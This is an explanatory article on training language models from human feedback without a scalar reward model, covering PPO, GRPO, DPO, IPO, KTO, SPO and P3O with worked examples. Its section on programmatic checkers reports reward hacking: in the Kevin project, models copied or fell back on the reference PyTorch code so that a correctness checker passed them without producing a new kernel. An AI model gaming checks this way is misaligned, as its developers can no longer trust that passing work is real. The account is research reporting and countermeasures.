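# Training Language Models on Human Feedback without a Scalar Reward Model

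## How language models are trained on a single reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. In the standard form, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a scalar reward model, that gives any response a single score. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to train without a scalar reward model, each of which removes or replaces a particular step of this procedure.

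A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about senators, executive orders and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model that had further training of the kind described below, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

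For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down what users want, so developers can't optimise for it directly. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny reply, where there is no workable formula for humour to put into a training objective. RLHF instead infers the objective from people's choices. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this assumes that a numerical score can express what the user wants and that a neural network can approximate that score. Most of the alternatives dispute the first assumption.

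The method is older than chatbots. In TAMER, an early system that Lambert counts among the precursors of RLHF, people scored an agent's actions one by one, and the system fitted a reward model to the scores. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used comparisons instead of scores. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text and established much of the vocabulary still in use. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set out the three-stage recipe that became standard, and later that year OpenAI said it had used the same methods to train ChatGPT.

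### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and good responses, then continue next-token training on only those examples. In early recipes, people wrote many of the responses. Developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than imitate users' questions. InstructGPT needed on the order of 10,000 examples for this stage.

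Fine-tuning of this kind shows the model one response and raises the probability of each of its tokens. It doesn't show the model which of two acceptable responses is better, or what to avoid. The later stages, which work on whole responses, supply that information. The fine-tuned model usually also serves as the reference policy, a fixed starting point that the model must stay close to during later training. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

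### From comparisons to a score

Annotators next see a prompt with two responses and say which they prefer. Their choices could in theory drive the training directly, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response the model samples. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that one of its training runs took 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or more than five million responses in total. Paying people to judge that many would be too expensive. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives cost as the reason for using a reward model, which learns from a limited number of comparisons and can then score any number of responses in place of the annotators.

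Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

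Suppose the two responses have scores of 2 and 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the probability that a person prefers the first is $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores. Any set of scores also puts the responses in a single order, so the model cannot represent a cyclic preference (A over B, B over C, C over A).

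To build the reward model, developers typically take the fine-tuned language model and attach a small layer that reads its internal state at the last token and puts out one number. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

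With the scores above, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the response that scored 2, and about 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. Training pushes the scores together in the second case much more strongly than it pushes them apart in the first. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, these pushes balance when the scores differ by about 1. The gap in reward therefore reflects how reliably people agree on a choice, not necessarily how much better one response is.

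### Raising the score without drifting away

The third stage trains the policy $\pi$ against the finished reward model. For each prompt the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. Maximising it alone would push the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, however strange. The second term, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference contributes about 2.3 to that average.

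A case with only two possible responses shows the trade-off between getting a higher score and staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the responses score 2 and 1, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives $\sigma(1/\beta)$ as the best probability for the higher-scoring response. This is 0.52 when $\beta$ is 10, barely above the reference policy's 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when $\beta$ is 1 and to nearly 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

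The penalty protects the language model's existing abilities. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model can score reliably. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a reward model fitted to limited data gives inaccurate values to inputs unlike those in its training set.

### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

The policy generates text by random sampling, and the reward model scores only the complete response, so there is no direct way to differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters. Policy-gradient methods instead sample a response, score it with the reward model, and adjust the parameters to make that response more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad, in proportion to how good or bad it was.

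Training algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score for the prompt, from each response's score. The difference is called the advantage. Without a baseline, if every score lay between 5 and 7, each update would push up the probability of the sampled response, even a poor one, and the better responses would become more likely relative to the poor ones only after many samples. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

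Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF work, learns its baseline with an additional network, the value function, which predicts the final reward at each token. In an example from Lambert, the final reward is 0.73, and the value function predicts 0.45 at the start of the answer and 0.71 near the end. Subtracting these predictions from the final reward gives early tokens an advantage of 0.28 and late ones 0.02, so most of the credit goes to the tokens where the predicted reward rose.

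PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and $A$ the advantage. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. Take a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 10%, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. Once the probability passes 12%, the objective goes flat and the token gets no further push from that batch. For a negative advantage the same thing happens below 8%.

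All this is expensive. PPO keeps four models in play: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function, which is usually about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to save the cost of the value function. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them all, and measures each against its own group:

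$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The rest of GRPO is close to PPO, including the clipping, except that GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token.

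Dividing by the standard deviation gives a correct answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct. In a group of 16, a correct answer gets an advantage of 1 if eight answers are correct, and 3.87 if it is the only one. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed dropping the division because of this bias, but adds that the rare successes on hard prompts may be exactly what the model should learn from.

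In DeepSeek's own comparison of PPO and GRPO on a mathematics task, PPO did considerably worse with the usual default for one setting, which governs how it computes advantages, but nearly matched GRPO after tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* favors GRPO mostly because it uses less memory and is more convenient. It also argues that a value function has difficulty predicting the outcome of a long chain of reasoning that the model may revise halfway.

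GRPO removes only the value function from PPO. It still needs a numerical reward for each response, although the advantage depends only on how the rewards within a group compare. DeepSeek ran GRPO on learned reward models for part of its training. *Sailing by the Stars* (Xiaobao Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, is therefore misleading when it describes GRPO as avoiding PPO's "reward and value model".

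### Programmatic checkers and reward hacking

A program can provide the reward score instead of a learned model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can compare the model's final answer with the reference and return 1 or 0. For code, a program can run the submission against a set of tests. These checkers require no preference data and no Bradley-Terry assumption. Training with them is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It covers only tasks whose results a program can test. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness was too hard to determine, and a checker cannot judge whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone.

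DeepSeek chose checkers for reasoning tasks because it had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the designers wanted it to measure. DeepSeek had no substitute for these models in general conversation, so it limited their use. The last reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 used preference-based rewards, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

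Checkers can also be exploited. *Kevin* (2025) describes a project to train models to write fast kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model was given a working reference implementation in PyTorch, a standard software library, and had to write a replacement. Smaller models often copied the reference instead, or added error-handling code that fell back on it. The checker rewarded these responses because their output was correct, even though they contained no new kernel. The developers' explanation, which fits the arithmetic above, is that when a model cannot yet solve the task honestly, the hacked attempts may be the only ones in a batch with a positive reward, and normalising the advantages gives them more weight. Using a stronger base model helped, but that model exploited the checker more subtly, by rewriting the trivial operations and leaving the computationally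 intensive ones in PyTorch. The developers then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

### The pipeline in its current form

Developers now treat the three stages as parts of a longer sequence called post-training. The open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Its preference stage used direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the pairs without a separate reward model. DeepSeek-R1's training alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Its last stage summed rewards from checkers, learned reward models and a rule that favoured answering in one language.

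The preferences used to train a reward model do not always come from humans. DeepSeek trained its scalar reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that another language model had judged. That model rated each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear average margin.

By 2026, according to the September edition of Lambert's book, several developers had moved to a branching method. They fine-tune one general model, train separate specialist models from it with extensive reinforcement learning, and then train one final model on its own outputs, using the specialists to guide training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Lambert adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about the technique.

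## What training without a reward can mean

Researchers often describe alternatives to the standard pipeline as "reward-free" or as working without a reward model. These phrases can refer to any of four properties:

- No separately trained reward model. Developers never fit a second network to score responses.
- Differences only. The method may score each response, but the policy's update depends only on how the scores of responses to the same prompt compare.
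- No underlying score. The method does not assume that people's choices follow from a value that each response has on its own.
- No number in the training signal. The policy learns from something like written comments, rather than from a score, a win rate or a choice coded as 1 or 0.

A method can have one of these properties without the others. P3O, which Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, has only the second. It trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and then updates the policy on the difference between two responses' rewards. GRPO with a learned reward model also has only the second property, because it subtracts the group's mean from each score. PPO lacks the second property, because adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes its updates until its value function has learned to predict the higher scores.

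Most of the confusion is about the first property, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is the main example. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that DPO "eliminates the reward model entirely", but they also list Bradley-Terry as its preference model. Both statements are defensible, because DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption without using a separate reward network.

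### DPO's implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective as standard RLHF, including the KL penalty. For a prompt $x$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This takes the reference policy's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The constant $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no policy does better, one can use the formula to eliminate $r$ from the objective, which becomes

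$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The second term does not depend on the policy being trained, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. DPO gets around this by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

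The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains gives the probability of a preference in terms of two policies, with no separate reward. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the annotators' choices with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

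where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This is the loss for training a reward model, with $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r$ the implicit reward.

The earlier example with two responses shows that the implicit reward preserves the difference between the original scores. The scores were 2 and 1, the reference policy chose each response half the time, and with $\beta = 1$ the best policy chose the first with probability 0.73. The implicit rewards are then $\log(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ and $\log(0.27/0.5) \approx -0.62$. Each is 1.62 below the original score, which is the value of $\log Z(x)$ here, so the difference between them is still 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward with the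 same differences between responses. DPO can therefore express exactly the same preferences as a Bradley-Terry reward model.

Training on each pair raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)$. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and rises to about 0.88 when the rejected response's is higher by 2. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and responding in dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters.

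DPO therefore removes the separate reward model, the value function, and the sampling of new responses during training. It keeps the reference policy and $\beta$, although Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implied KL constraint holds only at the optimum. It also keeps the assumption that each response has a score, so it still cannot represent cyclic preferences. If annotators unanimously prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, with equal numbers of comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest when the three implicit rewards are equal. The fitted model then assigns a probability of 50% to each of these preferences, even though the annotators were unanimous.

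*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) classifies DPO as "Offline, Reward-Based" and PPO as "Online, Reward-Based". It counts DPO as reward-based because DPO assumes that a reward function explains the preferences, even though it does not maintain one explicitly. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also counts DPO, and later versions that repeat it on fresh data, as methods for maximising an underlying reward.

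DPO's loss can still be used with a separate reward model. Tianhao Wu and colleagues ran an online version of DPO in which the policy generates new responses and a trained reward model supplies the preferences.

### IPO and KTO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, separate two approximations in standard RLHF. One replaces preferences between pairs with scores for single responses. The other trusts a reward model to score new responses that differ from its training data. DPO avoids the second but still depends on the first. To avoid both, they propose an objective that works on preference probabilities directly:

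$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\Big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed distribution that supplies the competing responses, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the inverse of the logistic function and the Bradley-Terry model holds, $\Psi(P)$ is the difference between the two responses' rewards, and the objective is the same as in standard RLHF. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead sets $\Psi(P) = P$, so the policy maximises the probability that its response is preferred to one from $\mu$.

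The choice of $\Psi$ matters most when annotators nearly all agree. The inverse logistic function is 4.6 at a probability of 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1. DPO therefore has a strong incentive to keep widening the gap between responses, whatever the KL penalty. Under IPO, going from 0.99 to 1 gains only 0.01. Its loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2},$$

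which sets a finite target for the gap. Take two responses that the reference policy considers equally likely, with $\beta = 1$. If 99 of 100 annotators choose the first, DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 0.99 and IPO's gives it 0.62. If all 100 choose it, DPO pushes the probability towards 1 at any value of $\beta$, while IPO stays at 0.62. A dataset with one judgement per pair is always unanimous in this sense. The evidence that IPO avoids overfitting in practice is thinner than the argument. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the supporting experiment was a synthetic bandit problem, a toy task of choosing among a few options.

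A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank the two responses wrongly. If the rejected response is ten times as likely as the chosen one under the reference policy and $\beta$ is 1, it is still about six times as likely as the chosen one under a policy that meets the target exactly.

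Another weakness, which IPO shares with DPO, is that the loss controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that this does not keep the probabilities near the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.2, and training changes them to 0.033 and 0.020. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio is almost exactly IPO's target, but the total probability of all other responses, which nobody compared, has risen from 60% to about 95%.

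IPO drops the assumption of an underlying score, since $P$ can contain cycles, but it still reduces each response to a number, its average win rate against $\mu$. In the cycle of A, B and C, if all three are equally likely under $\mu$, each has an average win rate of one half, so IPO does not move the policy toward any of them.

In Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), annotators label single responses as desirable or undesirable, much as users do with a thumbs-up button, instead of comparing two responses. KTO uses the same log-ratio of policy to reference policy as DPO. Following prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses, it treats each response as a gain or a loss relative to a baseline. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO, notes that KTO handles unequal numbers of good and bad examples well. *KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of preference-based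 methods. KTO needs neither a separate reward model nor the Bradley-Terry formula, but it keeps an underlying score because it assumes that a response is good or bad on its own.

### Rewards without a trained reward model, and rewards in several parts

An explicit formula can also replace a trained reward model. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built one for open-ended questions by multiplying three quantities: the number of words divided by 100, the share of three-word sequences that are not repeats, and the response's relevance to the question, measured by an existing text-retrieval model. A 150-word answer in which 90% of the sequences are distinct gets $1.5 \times 0.9 = 1.35$, which is then multiplied by its relevance. For questions with a fixed answer, they dropped the length term and measured similarity to a reference answer.

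They then trained policies with PPO on these rewards and used a strong existing reward model to judge the results. When the formula rewarded only length, the judge's scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the length reward kept rising. With the complete formula, the judge's scores rose throughout training. This method didn't require fitting a reward model to preferences, but the policy still maximised a scalar reward and could still exploit a bad one. The same is true of programmatic checkers.

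*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), by Zeqiu Wu and colleagues, replaces the single score with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and gives feedback on segments of a response as well as on the whole. Suppose a model answers a medical question in three sentences, with a wrong dose in the second and an irrelevant remark in the third. A single low score at the end doesn't show where the problems are. With fine-grained feedback, the second sentence receives a penalty for inaccuracy and the third receives one for irrelevance, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm can assign credit and blame more precisely.

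Training with several rewards is still reward-based training. Models trained on human feedback produce the rewards, and the policy learns to increase them. Reinforcement learning needs a single quantity to maximise, so developers have to combine the rewards, for example in a weighted sum, which again ranks all responses in a single order. Xiaobao Wu accordingly lists the method under scalar rewards, as a variant of RLHF.

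### Win rates and written comments

Swamy and colleagues describe the goal of SPO, their self-play method, as "truly reward model-free", yet SPO passes a number to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO. That number is a response's win rate against other samples from the policy, and a comment in the code outline labels it "Win-rate over queue as reward". The two descriptions are compatible because a win rate, unlike a conventional reward, depends on the other responses in the comparison.

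In the cycle where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, B's reward depends on how often the policy produces each response. If a tie counts as half a win and the policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, B wins 15% of its comparisons. If the policy shifts to producing C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, B wins 85%. No fixed score for B could match both rewards. Swamy and colleagues describe this as a reward model that depends on the current policy. SPO therefore uses numbers without assuming an underlying score. When people cannot judge each new response, it may also need a trained preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would choose. Nash learning, which trains a policy towards the equilibrium of a game between two policies, also uses numbers without assuming an underlying score, and may need a trained model.

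Only written feedback can keep numbers out of the training signal, and it doesn't always do so. Xiaobao Wu gives "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" as an example of a critique. If a developer extracts the 3 and passes it to PPO, it becomes a scalar reward. If the policy instead learns from the text, for example by imitating a response that someone revised using the critique, no rating enters the training signal. Training still involves computing a loss, as it does for all neural networks.

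The table lists the properties of each method in its usual form.

| Method | No separately trained reward model | Differences only | No underlying score | No number in the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | No | No | No | No |
| Fine-grained RLHF | No | No | No | No |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | No | Yes | No | No |
| P3O | No | Yes | No | No |
| PPO with a hand-written formula | Yes | No | No | No |
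| KTO | Yes | No | No | No |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash learning | Yes, but usually has a trained preference model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training directly on written feedback | Yes | No rewards to compare | Yes | Yes |

DPO, IPO and KTO get "No" in the last column because each learns from a coded judgement. The loss function uses even a choice between two responses as a number, and the choice comes without the annotator's reasons.

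### Papers and methods with similar names

Four papers in this area have a first author named Wu. Two date from 2023, and both can be cited as "Wu et al. (2023)". Tianhao Wu and colleagues wrote the one on relative feedback, which presents P3O, and Zeqiu Wu and colleagues wrote the one on fine-grained feedback. Kim and Seo use this citation for the fine-grained paper. The year does not reliably identify a paper either, since the bibliography of *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2024) dates the fine-grained paper to 2024. Xiaobao Wu wrote the 2025 survey of learning from rewards.

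The fourth, by Yue Wu and colleagues (2024), introduces Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). Swamy and colleagues' method has the same full name but is abbreviated SPO. SPPO is a method for language models, whereas Swamy and colleagues tested SPO mainly on simulated control tasks and left language models to future work.

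## The pairwise method of Wu et al. (2023)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to a prompt, so a reward model that scores them 12 and 11 fits the annotators' choices exactly as well as one that scores them 2 and 1. Comparisons therefore don't determine the level of the scores, which can vary from one prompt to the next.

PPO's updates nevertheless depend on the overall level of the scores until its value function has learned that level. Suppose each response is a single token and the policy produces each of two responses half the time. If the scores are 2 and 1 and the value function predicts their average, 1.5, the better response has an advantage of 0.5 and the worse one −0.5. If both scores rise by 10 and the value function still predicts 1.5, the advantages become 10.5 and 9.5, so PPO makes the worse response more likely when the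 policy samples it. The advantages return to 0.5 and −0.5 only when the value function's prediction reaches 11.5.

Tianhao Wu and colleagues designed Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) to avoid this problem. For each prompt, the policy generates two responses, the reward model scores both, and the update uses only the difference between the scores. P3O needs no value function, so it uses three models instead of PPO's four. One of the three is still a scalar reward model fitted to comparisons, so P3O cannot represent cyclic preferences.

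### Deriving the pairwise gradient

P3O starts from the ordinary policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise the average reward $J$. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, it is

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y} r(y)\, \nabla \pi(y),$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change this sum, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. Wu and colleagues subtract the policy's expected reward, which is the quantity that PPO's value function learns to predict:

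$$\nabla J = \sum_{y_1} \Big( r(y_1) - \sum_{y_2} \pi(y_2)\, r(y_2) \Big) \nabla \pi(y_1).$$

Since the probabilities $\pi(y_2)$ add up to 1, multiplying $r(y_1)$ by their sum changes nothing. Both rewards can then go inside the same sum:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y_1, y_2} \pi(y_2)\, \big( r(y_1) - r(y_2) \big)\, \nabla \pi(y_1).$$

The gradient $\nabla \pi(y_1)$ equals $\pi(y_1) \nabla \log \pi(y_1)$, so this expression is an average over two independent samples from the policy:

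$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi}\Big[ \big( r(y_1) - r(y_2) \big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1) \Big].$$

The labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ are arbitrary. Swapping them gives an equally valid formula, and averaging the two formulas gives what Wu and colleagues call the pairwise policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi}\left[ \big( r(y_1) - r(y_2) \big)\, \nabla \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} \right].$$

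Each pair raises the probability of the higher-scoring response relative to the other, in proportion to the gap in reward.

The formula holds in the earlier example. Let the policy choose the better response with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, and start at $\theta = 0$, where both responses have probability 0.5. With scores of 2 and 1, the expected reward is $1 + \sigma(\theta)$, whose slope at $\theta = 0$ is 0.25. In the pairwise version, half of all pairs contain one response of each kind, and each of these gives an update of 0.5. The other pairs contain the same response twice and give zero, so the average is again 0.25. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same update for every pair.

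Wu and colleagues acknowledge that P3O resembles a pairwise policy gradient that Jun Xu and colleagues published in 2020 for ranking tasks. P3O adds clipping and a KL penalty, which it subtracts from each response's reward before taking the difference between the two rewards.

### Importance weights and clipping

P3O, like PPO, can learn from a batch of responses after the policy has moved on from the version that generated them, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. It corrects for the mismatch with importance weights, $w_i = \pi(y_i)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i)$, which give more weight to responses that have become more likely since then. The gradient becomes

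$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[ \big( r(y_1) - r(y_2) \big)\, w_1 w_2\, \nabla \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} \right].$$

The weights multiply because the two responses are independent samples. If one response is now 1.5 times as likely as before and the other is 0.8 times as likely, the pair has a weight of 1.2.

To prevent large updates, Wu and colleagues tried two forms of clipping:

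- Separate clipping (P3O-V1) applies PPO's limits to the weight of each whole response instead of each token.
- Joint clipping (P3O-V2) limits $\log\big(\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2)\big)$ to within $\varepsilon$ of its old value. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and two responses that started out equally likely, the push stops when the higher-scoring one is about 1.22 times as likely as the other.

The two versions behave differently when the probabilities of both responses change by the same factor. Suppose both responses have become twice as likely. With separate clipping, the update stops raising the better response's probability but still lowers the worse one's. Joint clipping does not take effect, because the ratio between the two probabilities is unchanged.

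These limits apply to whole responses, which makes them much tighter than PPO's limits on individual tokens. If every token in an 80-token response becomes just 0.23% more likely, the whole response becomes 1.2 times as likely, which is the limit for separate clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

### Reward equivalence and invariance

Wu and colleagues call two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

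$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = \delta(x).$$

Equivalent rewards can rank responses to different prompts differently. If one response scores 5 and a response to another prompt scores 3, a suitable $\delta$ reverses their order without affecting the fit to the preference data. Wu and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should avoid comparing responses across prompts. They call an algorithm invariant if, on a fixed set of prompts and responses, it makes identical updates to the policy under any two equivalent rewards. Their Theorem 2 states that P3O and DPO are invariant and that PPO, for a given starting value function, is not.

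For P3O the proof is immediate, because $\delta(x)$ cancels in the difference. The result for DPO concerns the online version, since standard DPO has no separate reward to shift. In online DPO, the reward model labels $y_1$ as preferred with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$, so the shift cancels there too.

The proof for PPO is based on how the shift changes the advantages. PPO estimates the advantage at a token by mixing the final reward with the value function's predictions at later tokens, in proportions set by a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the final reward rises by $\delta$ and the value function stays the same, the advantages of the last tokens rise by nearly $\delta$, and the increase shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ at each step back. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\delta = 10$, the advantage of a token 50 places before the end rises by about 0.8.

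The theorem is correct but narrow. It compares updates made with the same value function. If the value function also started 10 higher, PPO's updates would not change, and an ordinary value function approaches the right level as it trains. In the example with two one-token responses, when the scores are 2 and 1 and the value function predicts 1.5, PPO's update to $\theta$, before clipping, is 0.25 whichever response the policy samples. With scores of 12 and 11 and the same prediction, the update is 5.25 after the better response and −4.75 after the worse one. The average is still 0.25, but the updates are about 20 times as large and half of them move $\theta$ in the wrong direction.

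In that example the shift only adds noise, but in longer responses it can also bias the average update if $\lambda$ is below 1. An early token gets more of the shift when the response ends soon after it, so a positive shift favours shorter responses until the value function adjusts to the shift.

How much this matters in practice depends on how widely a real reward model's levels vary between prompts and how quickly PPO learns them, and the theorem covers neither. Developers can centre the rewards to average zero, but this removes only a shift common to all prompts. Invariance also doesn't correct errors in the reward differences between answers. If a reward model overrates long answers, P3O trains on an overstated gap between a long answer and a short one.

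### Wu and colleagues' experiments

Wu and colleagues compared P3O with PPO and the online version of DPO on summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering users' queries from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The policies had six billion parameters for summarising, and either one or six billion for answering queries. They tried five learning rates for PPO and used the best one for P3O and DPO without further tuning, which if anything favoured PPO. They also doubled PPO's batch size so that every method trained on the same number of responses, although PPO then saw twice as many prompts.

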